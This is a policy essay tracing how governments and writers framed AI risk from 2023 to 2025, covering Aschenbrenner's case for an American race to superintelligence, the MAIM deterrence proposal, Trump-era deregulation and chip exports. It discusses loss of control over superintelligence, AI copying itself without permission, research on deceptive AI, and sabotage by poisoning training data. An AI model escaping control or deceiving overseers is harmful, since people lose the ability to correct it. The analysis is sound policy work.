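The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

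In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered participants' ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It may well have been due to chance, since the larger third experiment found no such effect.

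These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have to divide a budget among dangers that a participant can rate highly all at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the results leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

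The official texts of 2023 offer some evidence that leaders did not drop present harms in order to talk about extinction. Biden put fraud and discrimination near the top of his executive order, and von der Leyen followed the extinction statement with a plea to pass a law about AI already in use. According to the chair's summary from Bletchley, participants wanted present harms tackled with the same urgency as future ones. The leaders might have done more about present harms without the extinction warnings, but there is no way to test this.

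Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilized the public for long because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect such a danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Rishi Sunak, who had quoted the extinction statement as prime minister in 2023, therefore had little reason to fear that voters would punish him if he did no more than quote it.

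## The case for an American race to superintelligence, 2024 to early 2025

On 4 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the coming decade of AI. He had worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control machines smarter than people. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does complex intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and superintelligence soon afterwards. According to Lawfare, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. Like many who had signed the extinction statement, he thought people might lose control of superintelligence, but he concluded that the United States had to build it first.

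### Why Aschenbrenner wanted America to lead

Aschenbrenner argued that a country with superintelligence could defeat any country without it, that China could build or steal it, and that no treaty would stop the two governments from racing. He concluded that the United States had to build it first, with a large enough lead to be careful, and that only the government could manage this.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons beat it in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of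 one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's had been. He thought such a lead would probably defeat even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

American companies were well ahead in 2024, and he praised the export controls on chips. But Chinese factories could already make chips with the same generation of process used for Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for equal performance. Over the previous decade, China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China's main weakness was in algorithms, but he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could simply steal the American ones, or copy the weights of a finished model.

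Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a government that breaks a pause might win everything, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to break it too.

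His safety argument depends on the same lead. He wrote that developers might need to stop for six months while AI systems were rapidly improving other AI systems, or devote much of their computing power to learning to control them. The United States could do so with a two-year lead over China, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly rush ahead for fear that China would. Once an American victory was certain, Washington could offer its rivals a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on what they built. He had in mind the bargain in which countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with nuclear power.

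In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubted that a private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. He also thought it absurd to let a chief executive command the most powerful weapon ever made, and he expected competing companies to find it hard to agree to slow down. For readers who found this far-fetched, he pointed to March 2020, when much of the country went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks.

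He called this outlook "AGI realism" in *V. Parting Thoughts*. He contrasted it with the views of enthusiasts who denied the risks and of "doomers", whose calls for an indefinite pause he considered "clearly not the way". He said little else about that proposal.

### How far Washington went along

The essay quickly found readers in politics, including Ivanka Trump, who shared it online. Its effect on policy is harder to show. President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security on 24 October 2024, but his executive order of October 2023 had already called for one, so Aschenbrenner cannot have prompted it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the memorandum, which is nearly forty pages long, as the most comprehensive statement of American policy on AI and national security so far.

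In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", whom he did not name in his statement of policy. He told agencies to bring in foreign AI experts quickly, speed up permits for data centres and their power supply, and find weak points in the AI supply chain that a foreign government might attack. He judged that foreign states were almost certainly trying to obtain American advances in AI. All of this agreed with Aschenbrenner's advice.

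Biden's approach to safety differed from Aschenbrenner's. Biden's memorandum gave the American AI Safety Institute 180 days to try to test at least two leading models before their release, though companies could decline. Its staff would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could behave maliciously on its own. Biden also wanted to work with allies on international rules. He left development in private hands and did not make superintelligence a goal. Most of the memorandum therefore used national securitization to justify policies that it pursued through normal politics, with some risk management added.

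Less than a month later, a congressional commission asked for something much closer to The Project. Congress had set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to report on how trade with China affects American security, so, like Schmidt's commission, it had a national frame from the start. Its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 19 November, put AI at the top of its recommendations. The commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. It also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to ensure the project had national priority.

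Schmidt's commission had called general AI decades away in a draft of its report, and the final version, delivered in March 2021, did not ask for a programme to build it. Now another bipartisan body was asking for one. Its commissioners did not explain how anyone would control the result, and they defined AGI confusingly, as a system that would be "as good as or better than" people and also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

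The commission can only advise Congress. When two of its members explained the recommendation to Axios (2025) the following February, politicians of both parties were eager to outcompete China, but the new Trump administration and Congress planned little regulation of the industry. The leading AI companies remain in private hands. The administration later used the Manhattan Project comparison for its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on the essay, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner forecast the growth of computing and energy use better than the behaviour of governments. He expected Washington to tighten security, but it has loosened some export controls and approved commercial deals.

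His framing of the problem lasted better than his timetable. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI and also avert the existential risks the winner would still face. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, later said that democracies must lead in developing AI and set out two scenarios for 2028. In one, China catches up or moves ahead.

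### The securitization critique and the replies to it

In July 2024, a critic using Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure accused Aschenbrenner of promoting the kind of national framing that had defeated earlier efforts to protect humanity. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and only six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to the race with China and only one clearly referred to AGI's risk to the human species.

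Such counts are a crude measure of how Aschenbrenner framed the problem. He wrote at length about engineered pathogens and about machines that people cannot control, and one of his three tenets of AGI realism is "We need to not screw it up". His recommendations are better evidence, because almost everything he recommends doing before the United States has won would strengthen it and its allies, and he leaves shared restraint until afterwards, on American terms.

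The critic's more serious charge was that the essay would help to create the race it described. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was "descriptive", meaning that the government would step in whether anyone liked it or not. But Congress was unlikely to spend trillions of dollars on superintelligence unless somebody persuaded it that the nation's survival was at stake, and Aschenbrenner was trying to do that. If nobody did, the critic argued, superintelligence might take much longer to arrive, and states would give up fairly little by agreeing not to build it. This part of the critique now looks weak, because private companies have paid for enormous data centres without a government crash programme. Talk of national survival may still have helped them to get permits, chips and light regulation.

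The critic also doubted that Washington would ever use its lead to slow down for safety. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed. Officials who have won money and priority for AI by warning about China may find it hard to announce that there is now time to slow down.

Readers raised good objections besides the charge of circularity. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had been wrong to call the race inevitable, but said this did not make cooperation likely. Another saw no reason to think governments would ever accept AI as a threat to all humanity. A third expected Donald Trump to return to office and thought national security officials might be the only people who could interest his party in the danger. The critic answered that pessimism about a global agreement was no reason to support the most dangerous alternative, since governments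 could pursue technical standards, safety tests and better security at the laboratories without a race.

Another reader identified what may be the main disagreement, which is how hard superintelligence will be to control. Aschenbrenner was confident that researchers could learn to control it, perhaps with a few extra months of work at the critical time. A two-year lead would be very valuable if he was right, but if the problem takes decades, or has no solution that anyone can test in advance, the lead only determines which country loses control first. Dubach thinks that later research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism.

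### Would a lead decide anything?

In 2025 another critic, trained in international relations, challenged the military premise, arguing that most wars are limited and that how much a country will sacrifice to win often matters more than its technology. The American economy is more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war there, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Even the Gulf War partly supports this, since the coalition crushed Iraq's army but left Saddam Hussein in power, where he remained for another twelve years.

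The objection does not fully address Aschenbrenner's fear that a country could disarm a nuclear rival without taking significant losses. Such a country would not have to occupy Beijing or Washington to dictate terms. The critic replied that nobody should be very confident that superintelligence would make victory so easy, and that a country which prepares for total war signals hostile intentions and makes such a war more likely.

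The same critic doubted that American dominance would be stable, because other states often band together against a power that seems about to dominate them, and a temporary lead in AI might vanish before it produced anything decisive. The critic was partly responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued in January 2025 that chip controls could give the United States and its allies sole possession of the best models for a time. Amodei conceded that this might not last, but thought AI systems that help build better ones might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

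The critic wanted governments to single out particular dangers, such as AI that helps to make biological weapons, instead of treating all progress in AI as a security matter. The response to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, shows the difference. American politicians mostly worried that the company was Chinese. They could have worried more that anyone in the world could now download a model of that quality, which is a danger to China too.

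### Was China racing to build superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner wrote about what the Chinese government would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI, and thought it safest to assume that it would. He did not say that it was already racing. Jacob Helberg, one of the congressional commissioners, went further and told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission's 793-page report contains no evidence for this. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend an American programme. China's 2017 plan was mostly industrial policy, and companies and governments can compete hard over research and markets without trying to build superintelligence.

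Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could start one. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence was much weaker than American rhetoric suggested, and that this rhetoric could push China into doing so.

DeepSeek's model showed that Chinese engineers were closer to the frontier than many Americans had assumed, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that China could compete. But one company's success did not show that the Chinese government had decided to build superintelligence. In early 2025, American and Chinese companies were clearly competing, while a race between the two governments for superintelligence was mostly something that Americans predicted or recommended.

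Aschenbrenner could reply that by the time Beijing's intentions are clear, its spies will already have what they need. That is a strong argument for guarding model weights, which would be sensible even if China never entered a race, but a much weaker one for a Manhattan Project, because officials in Beijing would see it and might conclude that they had to start their own.

### Deterrence by sabotage

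In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different national strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and Schmidt came from opposite sides of the earlier debates. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and Schmidt had chaired the commission that told Congress in 2021 that America had to win. Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. All three agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence was a matter of national security and could give one state complete dominance, but they thought this was a reason not to race for it.

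Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China gains much from a bid for dominance through superintelligence if each expects the other to wreck it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. If the United States started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and its engineers lost control of the machine, China would be in mortal danger along with everyone else. If they kept control, the United States could dictate to China, and the Chinese government might not survive. Beijing would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

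They describe increasingly drastic measures. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, such as by blackmailing an employee into tampering with the training data, or by hacking the computers so that the finished model performs poorly. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as a precedent. If secrecy failed, the government could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building or threaten other targets.

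Hendrycks and colleagues think no state could protect a project to build superintelligence. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, even without a treaty.

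"Superintelligence Strategy" still argues that governments must work to keep the standoff stable. It recommends that they tell each other what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a site is keeping to the rules, would help governments avoid bombing a data centre that only runs a chatbot. The paper presents the standoff as a way to gain time for such measures, not as an arrangement likely to last for decades.

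They therefore reject the congressional commission's plan. Satellites would easily find a giant facility in the desert, and many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese citizens. They do not expect China to wait quietly while the United States finishes, and they consider extreme escalation the typical result. They also fear that racing governments would accept far too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They write that leaders afraid of losing to a rival might accept a more than ten percent chance of losing control of AI.

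MAIM is hard to place in either kind of securitization. As in Aschenbrenner's essay, the state is the referent object and the rival is a threat, but here uncontrolled AI is also a threat and the remedy is restraint. Each government would hold back for fear of how the other would respond, so they would not need to trust each other or care about humanity.

### Can rivals see enough, and would they stop in time?

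MAIM works only if each government can tell how close the other is to a decisive advance. Nuclear explosions are unmistakable, and satellites can count missile silos. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing more advanced AI, and they cannot detect a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies for this information, and observe that one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software is enough to get into most companies.

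If so, MAIM depends on the poor security that Aschenbrenner wanted to end. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their weights from terrorists and small hostile states, and measures that keep out North Korea will hinder China to some degree. As the laboratories become more secure, each government will know less about the other. Inspections could solve this, but the governments would have to agree to them first.

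*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives some support to the claim that sabotage is easy. It warns that a national project built from existing supply chains could end up with Chinese devices hidden in its data centres, and that moving those supply chains home would take years. But it treats these weaknesses as problems to reduce, not as a reason to call off the project. A government that followed this advice would reduce the vulnerability that is supposed to deter it from pursuing the project.

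Timing is another difficulty. Nobody has defined the point at which a large research programme becomes a bid for dominance, and companies approach that point through many small improvements. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that automated researchers might do ten years of work in one. A rival might then have only weeks to notice, decide and act. Officials who fear missing that moment will be tempted to attack early, perhaps because of a false report.

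The threat is also weaker than the one behind nuclear deterrence. A leader who starts a secret AI project expects, at worst, to lose the project, not the whole country as in a nuclear war. Suppose a president believes that saboteurs have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. An 80 percent chance of national destruction would deter almost anyone from nuclear war, but the president might accept losing a few data centres for a 20 percent chance of lasting dominance, and could try again later with whatever weights and methods the staff had saved. To deter such a gamble, a rival would have to threaten something more valuable than computers, which would increase the danger of war.

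Sabotage might also not stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that cyberattacks would usually be enough, and that clear warnings would stop either side from mistaking one for the start of a war. But a government cannot describe its secret methods precisely without helping the other side to block them. If Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas, an American president would be under enormous pressure to retaliate, whatever China had said beforehand about its motives. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that escalation could extend to broader hostilities, but they cannot guarantee that leaders would stop before that point.

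*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify that others were complying, and because a treaty without the threat of force would be worthless. Yet MAIM, the deterrence scheme it proposes, requires governments to detect much the same secret work that would violate a moratorium. Governments that can detect this work well enough to sabotage it can probably enforce an agreement against it. The critic who attacked Aschenbrenner in July 2024 had suggested a similar agreement, in which states would pledge not to build superintelligence and monitor each other, with force in the background. Both arrangements fail if governments cannot detect such work, but a mistake under MAIM could begin with an attack on a nuclear power.

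## Governments turn from AI safety to national advantage, 2025

By the time *Superintelligence Strategy* urged the great powers to hold back in March 2025, President Trump had already committed the United States to "global AI dominance". Over the following year American officials, and to a lesser extent British ones, replaced talk of safety with talk of security and national advantage. Some of their actions ended legal duties or gave agencies new ones, while others changed only the wording.

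### Trump revokes Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 measures he cancelled. Developers of the most powerful systems were no longer legally required to report their safety tests to the government, a duty that had gone further than their earlier public commitments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Congress had passed no law that could replace it.

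Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made American dominance in AI official policy, to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with this policy. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

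In *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and argued that they would stifle private companies and threaten the country's technological lead. "Onerous" seems a strong word for reporting rules, though someone who expected them to lead to licensing requirements had a reason to stop them early.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI risks, which had placed checks on developers, but he kept an order Biden had issued the previous week to help them by offering federal sites for data centres (Shepardson, 2025, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*).

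The following Monday, 27 January, American shares lost more than $1 trillion as investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap new models. Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries". David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised him on AI, said DeepSeek's success proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, because China had not burdened its companies with similar rules. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, points out that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Trump also said that DeepSeek's methods were good news, since "you don't have to spend as much money". He was talking about DeepSeek as a business competitor, and his reaction changed no law or budget.

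### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and named it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes this caveat with approval. The dangers Vance described came from foreign governments. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for spying and propaganda, and, according to The American Bazaar, he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft.

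More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Newsday (2025) reports that a spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain did not sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. He denied that Britain was following Washington.

The declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign at the Paris summit in February 2025 contained little warning about a threat to humanity, so their refusal was hardly a rejection of one. Its signatories pledged to make AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The declaration was not binding, so refusing to sign it had no legal effect. The refusal mattered more as a diplomatic signal. The United States and China had both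 signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI, but fifteen months later the United States would not join China in signing even a statement of general aims.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to deal with the risks of AI, but the first issue he listed was the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI.

### Two safety institutes change their names

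On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and will leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

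He was mostly right. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's scientific report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. The old worry about losing control of AI therefore remained after the institute was renamed, and so did the institute's funding. The science department (DSIT) plans to give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030. The AI Now Institute saw the change as a sign that Britain was turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence. It pointed to the renamed institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, although Kyle described that work as assessing what dangerous science AI makes possible.

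The American institute changed more. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed for too long under the guise of national security. According to the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

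It also received new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Another was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual task for a testing body. Biden had asked its predecessor to check whether American models might behave maliciously on their own. The new tasks also include looking for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI of adversaries.

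Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) thought the change marked a shift from managing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. Both have a point, since the center kept its work on weapons while its official purpose moved towards helping American companies win.

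The center's budget suggests that neither purpose was urgent. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put its allocation for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million, roughly an eighth of what Britain was spending. The administration then asked for $28 million for 2027. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the center, justified the increase, which could help pay for safety testing, by citing the need for American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

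### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI action plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, quotes the leading AI companies' responses. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could burden companies and so undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a "global AI competition" and wanted Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models with a single national framework. Amazon wrote that open markets best served national security.

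Less than two years earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, but in these submissions the danger was mostly that China would win. Amodei had already made a similar argument in July 2023, two months after signing, when he told the Senate that a pause would only hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values".

Abiri presents all these submissions as one campaign against regulation, which is a little unfair to Anthropic. Anthropic supported American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to using AI quickly, but it also wanted federal agencies to have "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". This was a request for more oversight, made in the language that this administration was most likely to accept. OpenAI and Google used the same national frame to ask for something quite different, relief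 from state laws.

The argument about competing with China did not persuade the Senate to block state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The moratorium came fairly close to an extraordinary measure, because it would have set aside the powers of fifty states for a decade. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, although senators of both parties talked readily about beating China. In December Trump tried another way and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

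### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It compares the contest in AI to the space race and recommends more than 90 federal actions to speed up research, build data centres and power plants, and spread American technology among allies. Several match what the companies had requested, including a recommendation that agencies consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome rules.

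The plan created no law and provided no money. Trump gave part of it legal force the same day by signing three executive orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI and stop federal agencies from buying models the administration considered ideologically biased.

The plan includes several safety measures that critics overlooked when they called it a surrender of safety. It acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and calls for research into making AI easier to understand and control. It also calls for CAISI to test leading models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Laboratories that receive federal money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which would make it harder for a terrorist to use a model's advice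 to make a pathogen. The plan also proposes ways to respond when AI systems fail and to check where exported chips end up.

The administration made a coherent case that the government should deal with specific dangers it could test for and otherwise leave companies alone, so that a democracy rather than China would set the terms for everyone else. The plan leaves out the possibility that American AI might escape American control. It treats the unpredictability of models mainly as an obstacle to using them in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Schmidt's commission had reasoned in much the same way in 2021. The plan also sets no point at which the United States would slow down, whatever the tests found.

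### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A year earlier, a congressional commission had used the same comparison for a programme to build artificial general intelligence. Trump's order instead directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories, and to train AI models that help researchers in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology.

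The Genesis Mission order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges and 270 days to show that the system could work on one of them. But it appropriates no money and depends on what Congress provides. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or some $30 billion in today's money, and the government built secret towns for it. Under the Genesis Mission, companies keep their models and staff and supply technology through partnerships. The order requires careful vetting of users and protection against espionage, as national laboratories already do.

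The comparison therefore reflects how officials wished to present AI more than what they built. They used the prestige of the Manhattan Project to promote a research programme that fits within normal politics. Nothing in the order suggests that they saw the project as a warning, though some of its scientists did by 1944.

### Does deregulation weaken the security it invokes?

Abiri calls the reasoning behind these policies the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country gives up safety rules to move faster, believing that speed will make it secure. He argues that the policy fails even when judged by security alone, because it works only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and the country ends up safer overall.

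He finds all three assumptions false. On one set of measures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that abolishes a safety rule to gain a few months goes without the rule for much longer than it keeps the lead. As for cost, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. If every country weakens its rules to get ahead, all of them become less safe, and the harm grows with time. At first, weak rules make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later they remove the screening that keeps small groups from getting biological weapons, and in the end rival governments race to deploy general AI that none of them can control.

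*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is most persuasive about dangers that a country's own companies create. American rules on American models protect Americans from those models whatever China does. The paper is weaker about dangers that cross borders. If a Chinese company releases a model that explains how to make a pathogen, strict rules in California will not stop anyone from downloading it, and an American official could reasonably say that only influence over China would help. The shrinking gap is also less decisive than Abiri suggests, because test scores can converge while one country has far more chips to run its models on. And a lead of two percent would matter a great deal if Aschenbrenner was right that AI will soon speed up its own development.

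The Action Plan sets no numerical limit on the risk that AI can impose on the public. The Cold War engineers whom Khlaaf and Myers West hold up as a model were willing to propose one for nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, later suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that society, not engineers, should decide how much risk to accept.

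### Selling chips to the rival

Officials' decisions on chip sales are a better guide to their beliefs than their speeches. If they believed that the nation's survival depended on staying ahead of China, they would presumably not sell China chips it could use to catch up.

In January 2025 the controls Biden had begun in 2022 were still taking effect. A Georgetown researcher told Meyer that they had cut China's capacity to train models by only 10 to 15 percent so far, but that the gap would grow as American companies installed newer chips. DeepSeek had said that access to chips was its biggest problem. In April the Trump administration tightened the controls by requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government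 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

Lutnick said that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument became harder to make on 8 December, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an improved version of a chip that Biden had barred in 2022, and that the government would take a 25 percent cut. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China, and the prosecutor described these chips as building blocks of AI superiority.

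In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the new policy into its rules. Officials would now judge applications for chips of this class case by case instead of refusing them by default. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the manufacturer sold in the United States, and Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. A House committee responded by backing a bill that would let Congress block such sales, as it can with arms sales.

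There is a serious case for selling Nvidia's chips to China. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, and the revenue will help Huawei to improve. American companies would lose both the money and their influence over how the world writes AI software. Beijing seemed to take this argument seriously, since it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. The same reasoning applied to the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to "promote continued American AI dominance".

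But this is a strategy for winning a market over many years. Nobody who expected a lead of a few months to decide the nation's fate would trade part of it for a quarter of the sale price. Sacks did not expect that, and wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had proved wrong and that several companies were advancing at about the same pace. The administration appears to have believed in a contest with China for wealth and military strength, a much milder belief than the talk of a race that America had to win. Officials argued against regulation as though any delay might be fatal, yet they were willing to shorten the American lead themselves when the terms were good. Members of Congress who opposed the sales took the national danger more literally than the White House did.

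### Red lines and a proposed ban on superintelligence

In the same months, people who saw AI as a threat to humanity made more specific demands. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, Hinton, Bengio and a co-founder of OpenAI. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement. They left the list to governments but suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human permission. Chinese and Western scientists had proposed similar limits in Beijing in 2024, without a deadline.

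The United States responded within two days, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that it would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Yet on 23 September Trump himself had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify that states were complying. This was a substantial proposal, because the 1972 treaty has never had inspectors, and it addressed a danger to everyone from weapons that AI might help to build.

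A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". Unlike the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, it both plainly named human extinction among the dangers and asked for an extraordinary measure.

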